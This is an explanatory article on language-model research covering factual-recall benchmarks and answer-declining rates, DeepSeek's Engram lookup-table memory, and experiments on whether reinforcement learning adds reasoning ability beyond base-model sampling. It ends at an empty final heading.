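Scores on factual tests have risen quickly, but they depend on both what a model can recall and how readily it guesses. On SimpleQA Verified, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The gain is equivalent to almost two in five of the questions the older model missed.

Comparisons between companies are less reliable because models differ in how often they decline to answer. Epoch AI found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. A low score could therefore reflect a tendency to decline as much as a lack of knowledge. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for mistakes, and it retired its older scores. The share of declined questions fell from an average of 15% to under 1%. The test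 now measures knowledge better, but it no longer measures whether a model declines questions it can't answer.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures both with 6,000 questions on 42 subjects in fields such as law, health and software. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models independently of their developers. The net score is in effect the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. When the test came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

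The test also has a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses wrongly on the rest has a rate of 100%, while a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. On one earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

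In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy and released a harder version with 3,000 questions. The models answer each question once, without tools. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate among the leading models (4%), and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (54).

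Any two of these figures are enough to calculate the share of wrong answers, but one alone is not. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro Preview come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* and are for the original, easier questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (original version) | 54% | 40% | 6% | 14 |
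| Claude Fable 5.1 (harder version) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (harder version) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

(The shares of wrong and declined answers, Carbon's accuracy and Gemini 3 Pro's net score are calculated from the published figures and rounded.)

Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. On a harder set of questions, Carbon's accuracy was about 5 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, and its rate of wrong answers was about 35 points lower. Most of the resulting gain in net score came from declining to answer rather than from recalling more facts.

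Accuracy has also improved. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the original version, 57%, according to Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.1 scored 11 points higher than that, on harder questions. The models did about equally well on published and unpublished questions, so there is no sign that developers trained on the published ones.

Reasoning traces may contribute to models' caution as well as their recall. In 2024, *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that OpenAI's first reasoning models declined to answer more often than GPT-4o, and suggested that they might be using their reasoning to recognize what they didn't know. Developers can also train a model to decline, with or without a trace, and the leaderboard can't distinguish the effect of that training from the effect of reasoning.

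### How much of a reasoning gain is recall

Reasoning models outperform models that answer immediately partly because reasoning helps them recall facts stored in their weights. Ma and Hewitt's tests give a rough idea of how much it helps. A reasoning trace raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by 15 points on TriviaQA, where there is almost nothing to derive, and by 55 points on competition mathematics. Better recall could explain some of the mathematics gain, since a model has to remember a theorem before it can apply it, but probably not most of it.

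On tests that require both expert knowledge and reasoning, the two are harder to separate. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of chemistry questions correctly without a reasoning trace and 75% with one. The extra 15 points could come from better deductions, or from remembering properties of a compound that it had failed to recall without the trace. To find out, a researcher could ask for each necessary fact separately, with and without a trace, and then give the model all of them in the prompt. If a trace still improved the model's score, that gain could not come from recalling those facts.

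## A separate lookup memory inside the model: Engram

A language model stores its facts in the same weights that do its computation, so it has to compute a fact instead of looking it up as an ordinary program would. In January 2026, researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University proposed Engram, a design that adds a lookup table to the network (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, 2026). They reported that, surprisingly, the table improved scores on some reasoning tests more than on tests of factual recall.

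### Rebuilding a name layer by layer

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from a 2024 study by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who put into ordinary language what a model's internal state represented at the word "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales". After the first two layers, the state represented a country in the United Kingdom. By the fourth it represented a royal title, and it didn't represent Diana herself until the sixth.

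The name is fixed, but the model assembles it from its parts every time it appears. Cheng and colleagues argue that this wastes layers that could do something harder. The waste may be smaller than it looks, since a layer can do several things at once and the six layers that help identify Diana may also be doing other work.

### From three words to sixteen rows

Engram looks up short sequences of tokens, or n-grams. Suppose the model has just read "Princess of Wales", and each word is one token.

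Engram first removes differences that rarely matter, such as capitalization, which shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%. At "wales", it then forms the pair "of wales" and the triple "princess of wales". A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion pairs and far more triples, too many to give each its own row in a table. Engram therefore uses a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns the token numbers into a row number. It applies eight hash functions to the pair and eight to the triple. Each function has its own table, so Engram retrieves 16 rows.

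Two unrelated phrases will sometimes share a row in one table, but they are very unlikely to share one in the other seven as well, so the full set of rows still distinguishes them.

A row contains numbers rather than text, and training sets them along with the rest of the network. Engram joins the 16 rows into one long vector and computes a key and a value from it, much as attention does for a token. A gate then controls how much of the value enters the network:

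gate = σ(h · k / √d)

h is the model's normalized internal state at "wales", k is the normalized key, d is the number of entries in each, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. Engram multiplies the value by the gate and adds the product to the internal state. If the text is about an evening at Toronto's Princess of Wales Theatre, the state may match the key less closely, and the gate can keep out most of the information about royalty.

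This version looks up sequences of at most three tokens, so the lookup can supply the title but not "Diana", and attention still has to connect the two. In the main experiments, Engram works at only two of the model's 30 layers, the 2nd and the 15th.

Cheng and colleagues call this conditional memory because each token uses only the few rows its phrase selects. Unlike the KV cache, the table is the same for every user and doesn't change after training, so it is a form of parametric knowledge.

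The table can be huge without slowing the model much. The row numbers depend only on the text, so a server can calculate them in advance and fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the first layer is running. With a table of 100 billion weights stored this way, Cheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of at most 2.8%. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included Alibaba Cloud engineers, reports a slowdown of 7% to 9% on different hardware. The team tested only the speed and discarded the retrieved vectors, because DeepSeek hadn't yet released any Engram weights.

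### How much of the model should be table

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. Cheng and colleagues asked how best to divide the rest between experts, which do computation, and a lookup table of stored information. They varied only this split, keeping the total number of weights, the number active per token and the training computation fixed.

The larger models had 9.9 billion weights, of which about 1 billion were active. The other 8.9 billion were divided between the experts and the lookup table. The loss was 1.7248 with all of them in experts, and it fell to its lowest value, 1.7109, with about 80% in experts and 20% in the table. Moving more weights into the table raised the loss again, and with about 40% in experts it was roughly back to the all-experts level. The loss plotted against the split forms a U, both for these models and for a second set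 with 5.7 billion weights. The best share for the table was 20% to 25% across the two sets.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The improvement of 0.0139 means the model gave the correct token about 1.4% more probability on average, for example 18.1% instead of 17.8%. The gain is small, but it required no extra weights or computation.

We would expect a U-shaped curve if the table and the experts do different jobs. Without a table, the model has to use its experts and attention to rebuild fixed phrases. A model with too few experts has plenty of stored phrases but can't do enough with them.

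The split with the lowest loss may not be the most useful one for users, though. Alibaba's Qwen team ran similar experiments for its own n-gram table, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that the split with the lowest loss did not have the highest benchmark accuracy. Enlarging the table also kept lowering the loss after accuracy had leveled off.

### The comparison at equal size

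For the main test, Cheng and colleagues trained two models with 26.7 billion weights each, 3.8 billion of them active per token, on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. MoE-27B had 72 experts to choose from in each expert layer. Engram-27B had 55, and the weights saved went into a lookup table of 5.7 billion weights. A third model, Engram-40B, had the same 55 experts and a larger table of 18.5 billion weights.

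| Test | MoE-27B | Engram-27B | Gain | Engram-40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4% | 60.4% | +3.0 | 60.6% |
| CMMLU (a Chinese counterpart) | 57.9% | 61.9% | +4.0 | 63.4% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8% | 50.7% | +1.9 | 51.8% |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2% | 19.4% | +0.2 | 21.2% |
| BBH (puzzles and language tasks) | 50.9% | 55.9% | +5.0 | 57.5% |
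| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1% | 73.8% | +3.7 | 76.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8% | 40.8% | +3.0 | 38.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3% | 30.7% | +2.4 | 30.6% |

(ARC-Challenge has nothing to do with ARC Prize's games. The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but that is the gain on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test.)

Engram-27B beat MoE-27B on every benchmark in the comparison, which is probably not luck. The individual gains are less certain. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 3-point gain amounts to five problems, and Engram-40B solved four fewer than Engram-27B. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the larger model needed more training, since its lead in loss was still growing when training ended.

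These were also lightly trained base models. DeepSeek has since released a model trained on 45 trillion tokens, about 170 times as many, and a lookup table's advantage could grow or shrink with that much more training.

### Better recall from the prompt

Cheng and colleagues then trained both models on longer texts of up to 32,768 tokens and tested them with RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks. A better model usually does better on long inputs whatever its design, so they also used a copy of Engram-27B saved earlier in pretraining, when its loss matched that of the finished MoE-27B.

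| Task | MoE-27B | Engram-27B, equal loss | Engram-27B, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One needle | 100.0% | 97.6% | 99.3% |
| Several needles requested at once | 84.2% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Variable tracking | 77.0% | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| Most frequent words | 73.0% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Common words | 4.5% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Question answering | 34.5% | 37.5% | 40.5% |

Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains to the lookup table, which they say reduces the attention needed to join neighboring words and leaves more for distant ones. They don't measure this effect directly. The gains are also uneven, with a small loss on the easiest task and almost no change on common words. The input of 32,768 tokens is short by current standards.

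The variable tracking row is the most informative. In a simple version of the task, the model might get a long text with three statements scattered through it (X1 is 48213, X2 equals X1, and X3 equals X2) and have to name the variables whose value is 48213. The assignments exist only in the prompt, so no table of stored phrases can contain the answer, and something about how the model processed the text must have improved.

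### Does a table make the network deeper?

Cheng and colleagues attribute the reasoning gains to greater effective depth, the number of layers an ordinary model would need to reach the same stage of processing. If the table supplies a phrase at layer 2, the layers that would have assembled it can work on the question instead. Depth limits how many sequential steps a model can do before it writes a token, so freeing a few layers could improve its reasoning.

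The Engram paper tests this in two ways. The first test feeds the internal state after each layer straight into the final output step, which shows what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. Predictions from Engram's early layers were closer to its final predictions than MoE-27B's early predictions were to its own.

That fits the explanation, but it would also happen if the table simply completed common phrases. After "Princess of", a table of pairs and triples can suggest "Wales" immediately. The early prediction then looks finished, even though the model hasn't reasoned any further.

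The second test compared layers across the two models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two layers agree on which inputs are similar. For each Engram layer, Cheng and colleagues averaged the positions of the five most similar MoE-27B layers, giving more weight to closer matches. Layer 5 of Engram-27B corresponded to about layer 12 of MoE-27B.

The researchers took these measurements at the last token of named entities, such as people and places, where a phrase table should help most. The result is good evidence that Engram recognizes names earlier. Seven layers would be a lot in a network of 30, but the result doesn't establish that the model has seven more layers for algebra, or that it uses the layers it saves for reasoning.

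Experiments with a smaller, 12-layer model support part of the account. A single table worked best at layer 2 and became less useful the deeper it was placed. Layer 1 was slightly worse, probably because the gate has no context to compare with until after one round of attention. Splitting the table between layers 2 and 6 worked slightly better than using layer 2 alone. The effective-depth explanation predicts that an early table works better, but the same would be true if the table were just a store of facts, because facts that arrive early are available to more of the layers that use them.

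Removing the gate was among the changes that hurt most, so the model depends on being able to ignore what it looks up.

### Knowledge hidden in reasoning tests

A simpler explanation of the benchmark gains is that the tests depend on knowledge as well as reasoning. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and BBH includes movie recommendations and sports questions alongside its logic puzzles. Programming problems are also easier for a model that knows the usual function names. The largest gain in the comparison, 7.5 points, was on matching lines of classical Chinese poetry, where familiarity with set phrases should help a great deal.

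However, Engram-27B doesn't seem to recall many more facts than MoE-27B. It scored only 0.2 points higher on PopQA and 1.9 higher on TriviaQA, the purest tests of knowledge, but 5.0 higher on BBH. If extra knowledge explained the whole improvement, the knowledge tests should have gained most.

The table does keep facts in a different place. When Cheng and colleagues switched it off in the finished model, the model retained only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81% to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. So the table took over facts that the experts would otherwise have stored, and the total hardly grew. This is consistent with their explanation, because experts with fewer facts to store could specialize in other work. But freeing experts is different from freeing layers, and the benchmark scores can't distinguish the two.

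The switch-off test also has a weakness, because the model learned to work with the table and removing it disturbs everything downstream. Cheng and colleagues therefore concentrate on facts and reading, because results for mixed tasks would be too noisy to interpret.

Tests that need no outside knowledge would separate the explanations better. Variable tracking is close to such a test, and scores on it improved by 10 points at equal loss, so knowledge can't explain all of the gains. But variable tracking requires following links through a long text, so better attention could explain the improvement without any added depth. Present evidence supports fairly well the claim that a lookup table improves more than factual recall. It is plausible, but largely untested, that the table does so by deepening the network.

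Cheng and colleagues tested only base models. The benefit of extra depth may be smaller in models that reason before they answer, because a reasoning trace already adds sequential steps.

### Engram in released models

By autumn 2026, two downloadable models had tables of this kind. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a model with 196 billion Engram weights and 552 billion weights in its main network. DeepSeek kept most of the original design but added sequences of four tokens, which had slightly worsened results in a small table. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion weights in its main network and 51 billion in a similar table at a single layer. The tables account for about 27% and 30% of the two models' idle weights, not far above the 20% to 25% that worked best in the small experiments.

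V4.1-Flash is the clearest example of a leading model with Engram, since DeepSeek reports that it matches closed frontier models on standard agent benchmarks. The developers of those closed systems publish too little about their architecture for outsiders to know whether the models use anything similar.

It is unclear how much of V4.1-Flash's efficiency comes from Engram, because DeepSeek changed the training data and much of the architecture at the same time. DeepSeek says that the base model has about the same knowledge, reasoning and coding ability as V4-Pro's with a third of the weights. That count leaves out Engram's table, and including it raises the figure to nearly half.

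In *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), outside researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tencent later tested both models by setting every row of the tables to zero. V4.1-Flash's score on PopQA fell from 52.4% to 15.6%, though its wrong answers were still well formed. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's score fell less, from 39.6% to 26.7%. On TriviaQA, V4.1-Flash kept 83% of its score, whereas the small Engram-27B had kept 29%. This is probably because a much larger network trained on far more text stores the popular facts itself and needs the table mainly for obscure ones.

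The gate values are consistent with this. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", Chen and colleagues measured a gate of 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". V4.1-Flash correctly named Anthony Burgess, but it answered Ellen Gilchrist when the researchers stored the table at roughly one bit per number. Across PopQA, storing the table this way lowered scores by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 points on the most popular quarter.

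So in a fully trained model, the table contributes most on rare names, and common phrases get small gates. This is slightly at odds with the original argument that much of the benefit comes from no longer rebuilding stock phrases such as "by the way". The two accounts can both be right, because rare names may well take the most layers to assemble. All of Chen and colleagues' tests measure knowledge, so they don't show how the table affects reasoning.

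Other groups have mostly tried to improve the design, in models of up to 8 billion weights. According to Chen and colleagues' survey of this work, one variant, TN-gram, reaches the same loss with 20% to 27% fewer table weights, while another, Engram-Nine, gives the most common phrases their own rows and gains nothing. *Forking* (2026) rebuilds a small DeepSeek-style model with Engram to study overfitting, so it doesn't check the benchmark gains. None of these studies repeats the 27-billion-weight comparison. The survey also includes Bi and colleagues' study of scientific reasoning, which found that conditional memory helped with some questions and hurt with others. They therefore send only some inputs through the table.

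## What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

Engram-27B and the model it was compared with were both base models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves performance on hard mathematics far more than a lookup table does. In one experiment described below, it raised a small model's score on competition problems from 10% to 19%. Researchers disagree about whether the training only makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent or also leads to solutions that the base model could not have produced.

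### One round of training

In each round, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Under GRPO, the algorithm that most of the studies below use, each answer then gets an advantage, which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces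 any pointless detour in a right answer. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

If all eight answers are wrong, the average reward is zero, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that these are the problems for which it most needs a new approach. Whether a hard problem teaches the model anything therefore depends on how often a right answer turns up:

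| Chance that one sample is right | At least one right in 8 | In 64 | In 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 27% | 72% |
| 0.05% | 0.4% | 3% | 12% |

A model that solves a problem in 5% of samples will solve it at least once in 64 samples 96% of the time. If training raises that 5% to 60%, the success rate with one attempt (pass@1) rises by 55 points, but the success rate with 64 attempts (pass@64) rises by less than 4. So if reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, the gain should be large with one attempt and shrink as the number of attempts grows, while a new ability should still be visible with many attempts.

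### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence for selection comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested open models of up to 32 billion weights on mathematics, programming and visual problems, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

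Reinforcement learning moved success rates on individual problems closer to 0% or 100%. On Minerva, a model with 7 billion weights solved more problems nearly every time after training and fewer only occasionally, but the number it never solved also rose. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. In another run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell as training went on.

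Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, similar to the base model's own most typical responses. This evidence is fairly weak, because it covers only two problems with 16 responses from each model, and because perplexity is an average over tokens, so a few unlikely but decisive tokens may barely change it. Suppose the base model gives 499 tokens of a solution a probability of 90% each, and one crucial token a probability of 0.1%. The perplexity is 1.13, compared with 1.11 if the crucial token were as likely as the others, yet the base model would almost never produce that token.

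Zhou (2026) argues in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that training on right answers can make a model lose solutions, because rare right answers can disappear before training has sampled and reinforced them often enough. A solution with a 0.5% chance of being sampled appears in only 4% of groups of eight answers. In the other 96%, training doesn't reinforce it, and updates from other answers and other problems can lower its probability.

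Zhou tried training normally on problems that the base model solves often enough, while keeping the model's behavior close to the base model's on problems it solves less often. Across three training runs, this improved both pass@1 and large-k results over ordinary GRPO on a set of olympiad-level problems. So the loss of rare solutions seems to be a side effect that better training can reduce. When a trained model falls behind its base model at large k, it may still have gained some new solutions, but fewer than it lost.

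### A different way to sample

If reinforcement learning only selects among a base model's answers, a better sampling rule should achieve the same result without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests a rule called power sampling. It raises the probability of every complete answer to the fourth power and rescales the results, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

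Low-temperature sampling favors likely tokens one at a time, whereas power sampling favors likely whole answers. Suppose a model gives one answer starting with "Let" a probability of 40%, and three answers starting with "First" a probability of 20% each. At a temperature of 1/4, the weights are 0.4⁴ for "Let" and 0.6⁴ for "First", so the model starts with "First" 84% of the time. With power sampling, the weights are 0.4⁴ and 3 × 0.2⁴, so 84% of the time it starts with "Let", which leads to the single most likely answer.

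There are far too many possible answers to calculate these probabilities exactly, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, then rewrites everything after a random point. It chooses between the old and new versions at random, with odds that favor the more likely one. It repeats the rewrite and the choice ten times before adding the next block. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

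The scores below are for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

Power sampling comes close to the trained model on MATH-500 and GPQA and beats it on HumanEval. However, sampling the base model at a low temperature, which makes its output less random and takes no extra compute, provides two-thirds of the trained model's gain on MATH-500. The HumanEval result is also less impressive than it looks, because the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems. For another model in the study, Phi-3.5-mini, this training lowered the HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, making it easier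 to beat.

On harder problems, power sampling did much worse. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it with Qwen3-4B on AIME problems. On the 2024 competition, it scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% for the trained model. On the 2025 competition, it scored 13.8%, about the same as always choosing the most likely token (13.3%) and well below the trained model (22.9%).

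The sampler's settings may partly explain the poor AIME results. Zhang, Lu and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens and kept the original 16 blocks, which would make each block 512 tokens long instead of 192. They also kept ten rewrites per block, although Karan and Du note that longer blocks need more. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. These results show that this version of power sampling fails on AIME, but a more thorough search of the base model's answers might do better.

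### The first two tokens

Starting a base model's answer for it can also improve its accuracy. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first two tokens of each response and let the base model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model, the first token was a period with two line breaks and the second was "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, while a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the level of its trained version.

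The researchers chose these openings without using an answer key. They collected 20 openings that the base model was likely to write, used each one to sample 16 answers to each of 30 problems, and picked the opening whose answers agreed with one another most often.

Reinforcement learning pushes the models toward the same openings. It raised the probability of the two-token opening from 14% to 65% in Olmo and from 4% to 58% in Qwen. After the first two tokens, the base and trained models mostly made similar predictions when given the same text.

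The opening lengthened Olmo's average response from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens. But other openings produced responses about twice that long and scored lower than no fixed opening, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Wang and colleagues traced the effect to mid-training, a late stage of a base model's training that uses more carefully selected data. In Olmo's data for this stage, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces start with "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of the data and trained the model again. When responses started with "Chicken", this model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data.

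So Olmo learned to write long, careful solutions before its reinforcement learning began, and the opening mainly triggers that style. Because the traces are synthetic, other models presumably wrote them, and those models may have had reinforcement learning. If so, some effects of reinforcement learning are already in the base model's training data, and the comparison understates what it contributes overall.

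### Changing one token in 25

Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning raised the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Starting the base model's response with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%, only about a third of that gain.

To find the rest, they ran the base model and the trained model side by side on the same text. Where the two models agreed on the most likely next token, the base model sampled the next token as usual. Where they disagreed, which happened at about 4% of tokens, the program used the trained model's choice. This hybrid scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

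In an average response of 6,200 tokens, 4% is about 250 tokens, though the paper describes these as "a few decisions". Many probably don't matter. In successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the changes were to ordinary words, such as paraphrases. Others clearly helped. In one response that had reached a total of 809, the trained model's next word was "Wait", and a check for double counting followed.

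The trained model has learned which token to choose in a particular context. Inserting "Wait" by rule at points where the trained model often used it lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. The improvement also isn't just a result of less random sampling, because using the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed gave an accuracy of only 14.7%, even with the "Alright" opening.

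Zhang, Lu and colleagues then gave all three systems more attempts on the same 120 problems:

| Qwen3-4B on AIME | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The base model catches up with the trained one at k = 256, much as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. The hybrid outperforms both, and its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. Most likely, the trained model's choices help on more problems than its own score at k = 256 suggests, but its outputs have become too uniform for it to benefit fully. This doesn't prove that any solution was new, since the base model might also have found it with more samples.

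### The 29 problems that training fixed

A more direct test is whether a base model can solve, with more attempts, the problems it otherwise gets right only after training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. When the base model always chose the likeliest token, it failed 29 problems that the trained model got right. With 64 sampled answers per problem, the base model solved all 29.

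The result supports selection, but only for easy problems, since the base model already solved these 29 problems in 23.5% of samples on average. GSM8K answers are also often small whole numbers, which a model can sometimes get right through faulty reasoning.

Du and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with showing the base model a few worked examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, the examples raised the base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the same as the 76.0% scored by the model trained with reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to only 45.2%, while the trained model scored 61.4%. Like power sampling and fixed openings, worked examples recover most of the gain from reinforcement learning on easier problems and much less on harder ones.

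Some of the apparent gain in reasoning comes from learning to format answers correctly. In this study, the model had to put its answer inside a special tag or box to earn the reward. A short training run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct raised the share of responses with both the right answer and the right format from 5.0% to 17.5%, but accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. In one example, the base model correctly calculated the answer, 7, but got no credit because it left out the tag.

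### Longer training

Du and colleagues found that the gains from this short run leveled off because the training schedule had reduced the size of each update. When they trained for another 2,000 steps with updates of constant size, accuracy regardless of format reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model. They describe this as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

Better formatting can't explain this improvement, which makes it the right kind to look for. But the paper gives no margin of error for it. The margins for the shorter run imply about 120 test questions, and if the longer run used the same number, the gain is 13 questions and could be chance. More importantly, the result measures accuracy with one attempt, and the paper doesn't report pass@k for this run, so the model may only have become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

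### When training reaches new problems

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) gives stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability. The researchers trained small models, with 100 million weights, from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen, which is impossible with models trained on the web.

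Each problem is a chain of arithmetic operations written as a story, for example about animals in several zoos. Pretraining used problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with 200,000 samples of a chosen difficulty and tested the models on problems with up to 20 operations. A solution counted only if every step and the final answer were correct.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whatever problems the model trained on, as expected if training only made it select solutions it could already find more often. On longer problems, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations also raised pass@128, by up to 42 points. The base model could solve some problems of that length given many attempts, so training had correct answers to reinforce. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which the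 base model almost never solved, was much less useful.

The models also needed some exposure to a type of problem in pretraining for reinforcement learning to carry over to it. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the share of pretraining data that came from a less common kind of story, using only the simplest problems of that kind. Later reinforcement learning carried over to those stories when the share was 1%, even for problems with 20 operations, but not when it was 0.1% or zero.

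Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability when pretraining covered the task only lightly and the training problems are at the edge of what the model can do. On this account, some studies found that reinforcement learning only selects among solutions the base model can already produce because they used familiar types of problems. Competition mathematics problems and their solutions, for example, are common on the web, so base models have probably seen most of the standard methods.

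Selection among steps could also produce new ability on whole problems. Suppose a base model gets each step of a calculation right 70% of the time. It will solve a problem with 16 steps about 0.3% of the time, and pass@128 will be 35%. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve the longer problem 44% of the time, and pass@128 will be almost 100%. The model can then do problems that were mostly out of reach, although training only made each familiar step more reliable. (This assumes that errors in different steps are independent.)

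Larger models may need more than ordinary reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues tested five open models of 7 to 8 billion weights on AIME and MATH-500. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, while a three-round curriculum raised it by 9.8 points over the base models. In each round, the researchers sampled every training problem up to 256 times to measure its difficulty for the current model, gave the model written solutions to 20 problems near its limit, and ran reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

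The written solutions came from a teacher, so the model did not discover all of the improvement on its own. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation, which trains a model on the solutions of a stronger one, raises the whole pass@k curve. But distillation normally uses far more than the few dozen solutions used here. These may have helped mainly by getting the model to produce its first right answers, which reinforcement learning could then make more frequent.

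### Lucky guesses at large k

Pass@k can make a base model look better than it is because it counts lucky guesses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. A model can guess better than that, for example by ruling out answers that are too large. The base model's 61.6% on AIME at k = 256 probably includes some lucky guesses. The trained model can guess too, but its answers vary less, so it benefits less from extra attempts.

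Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out an ambiguous case. These samples are small, but they suggest that most of the base model's successes were real. Programming is a better check because it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing. The base models overtook the trained ones at large k there too.

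Lucky guesses therefore weaken the case for selection but don't overturn it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue checked every step, so lucky guesses can't explain the gains they found at large k.

### Small experiments and frontier models

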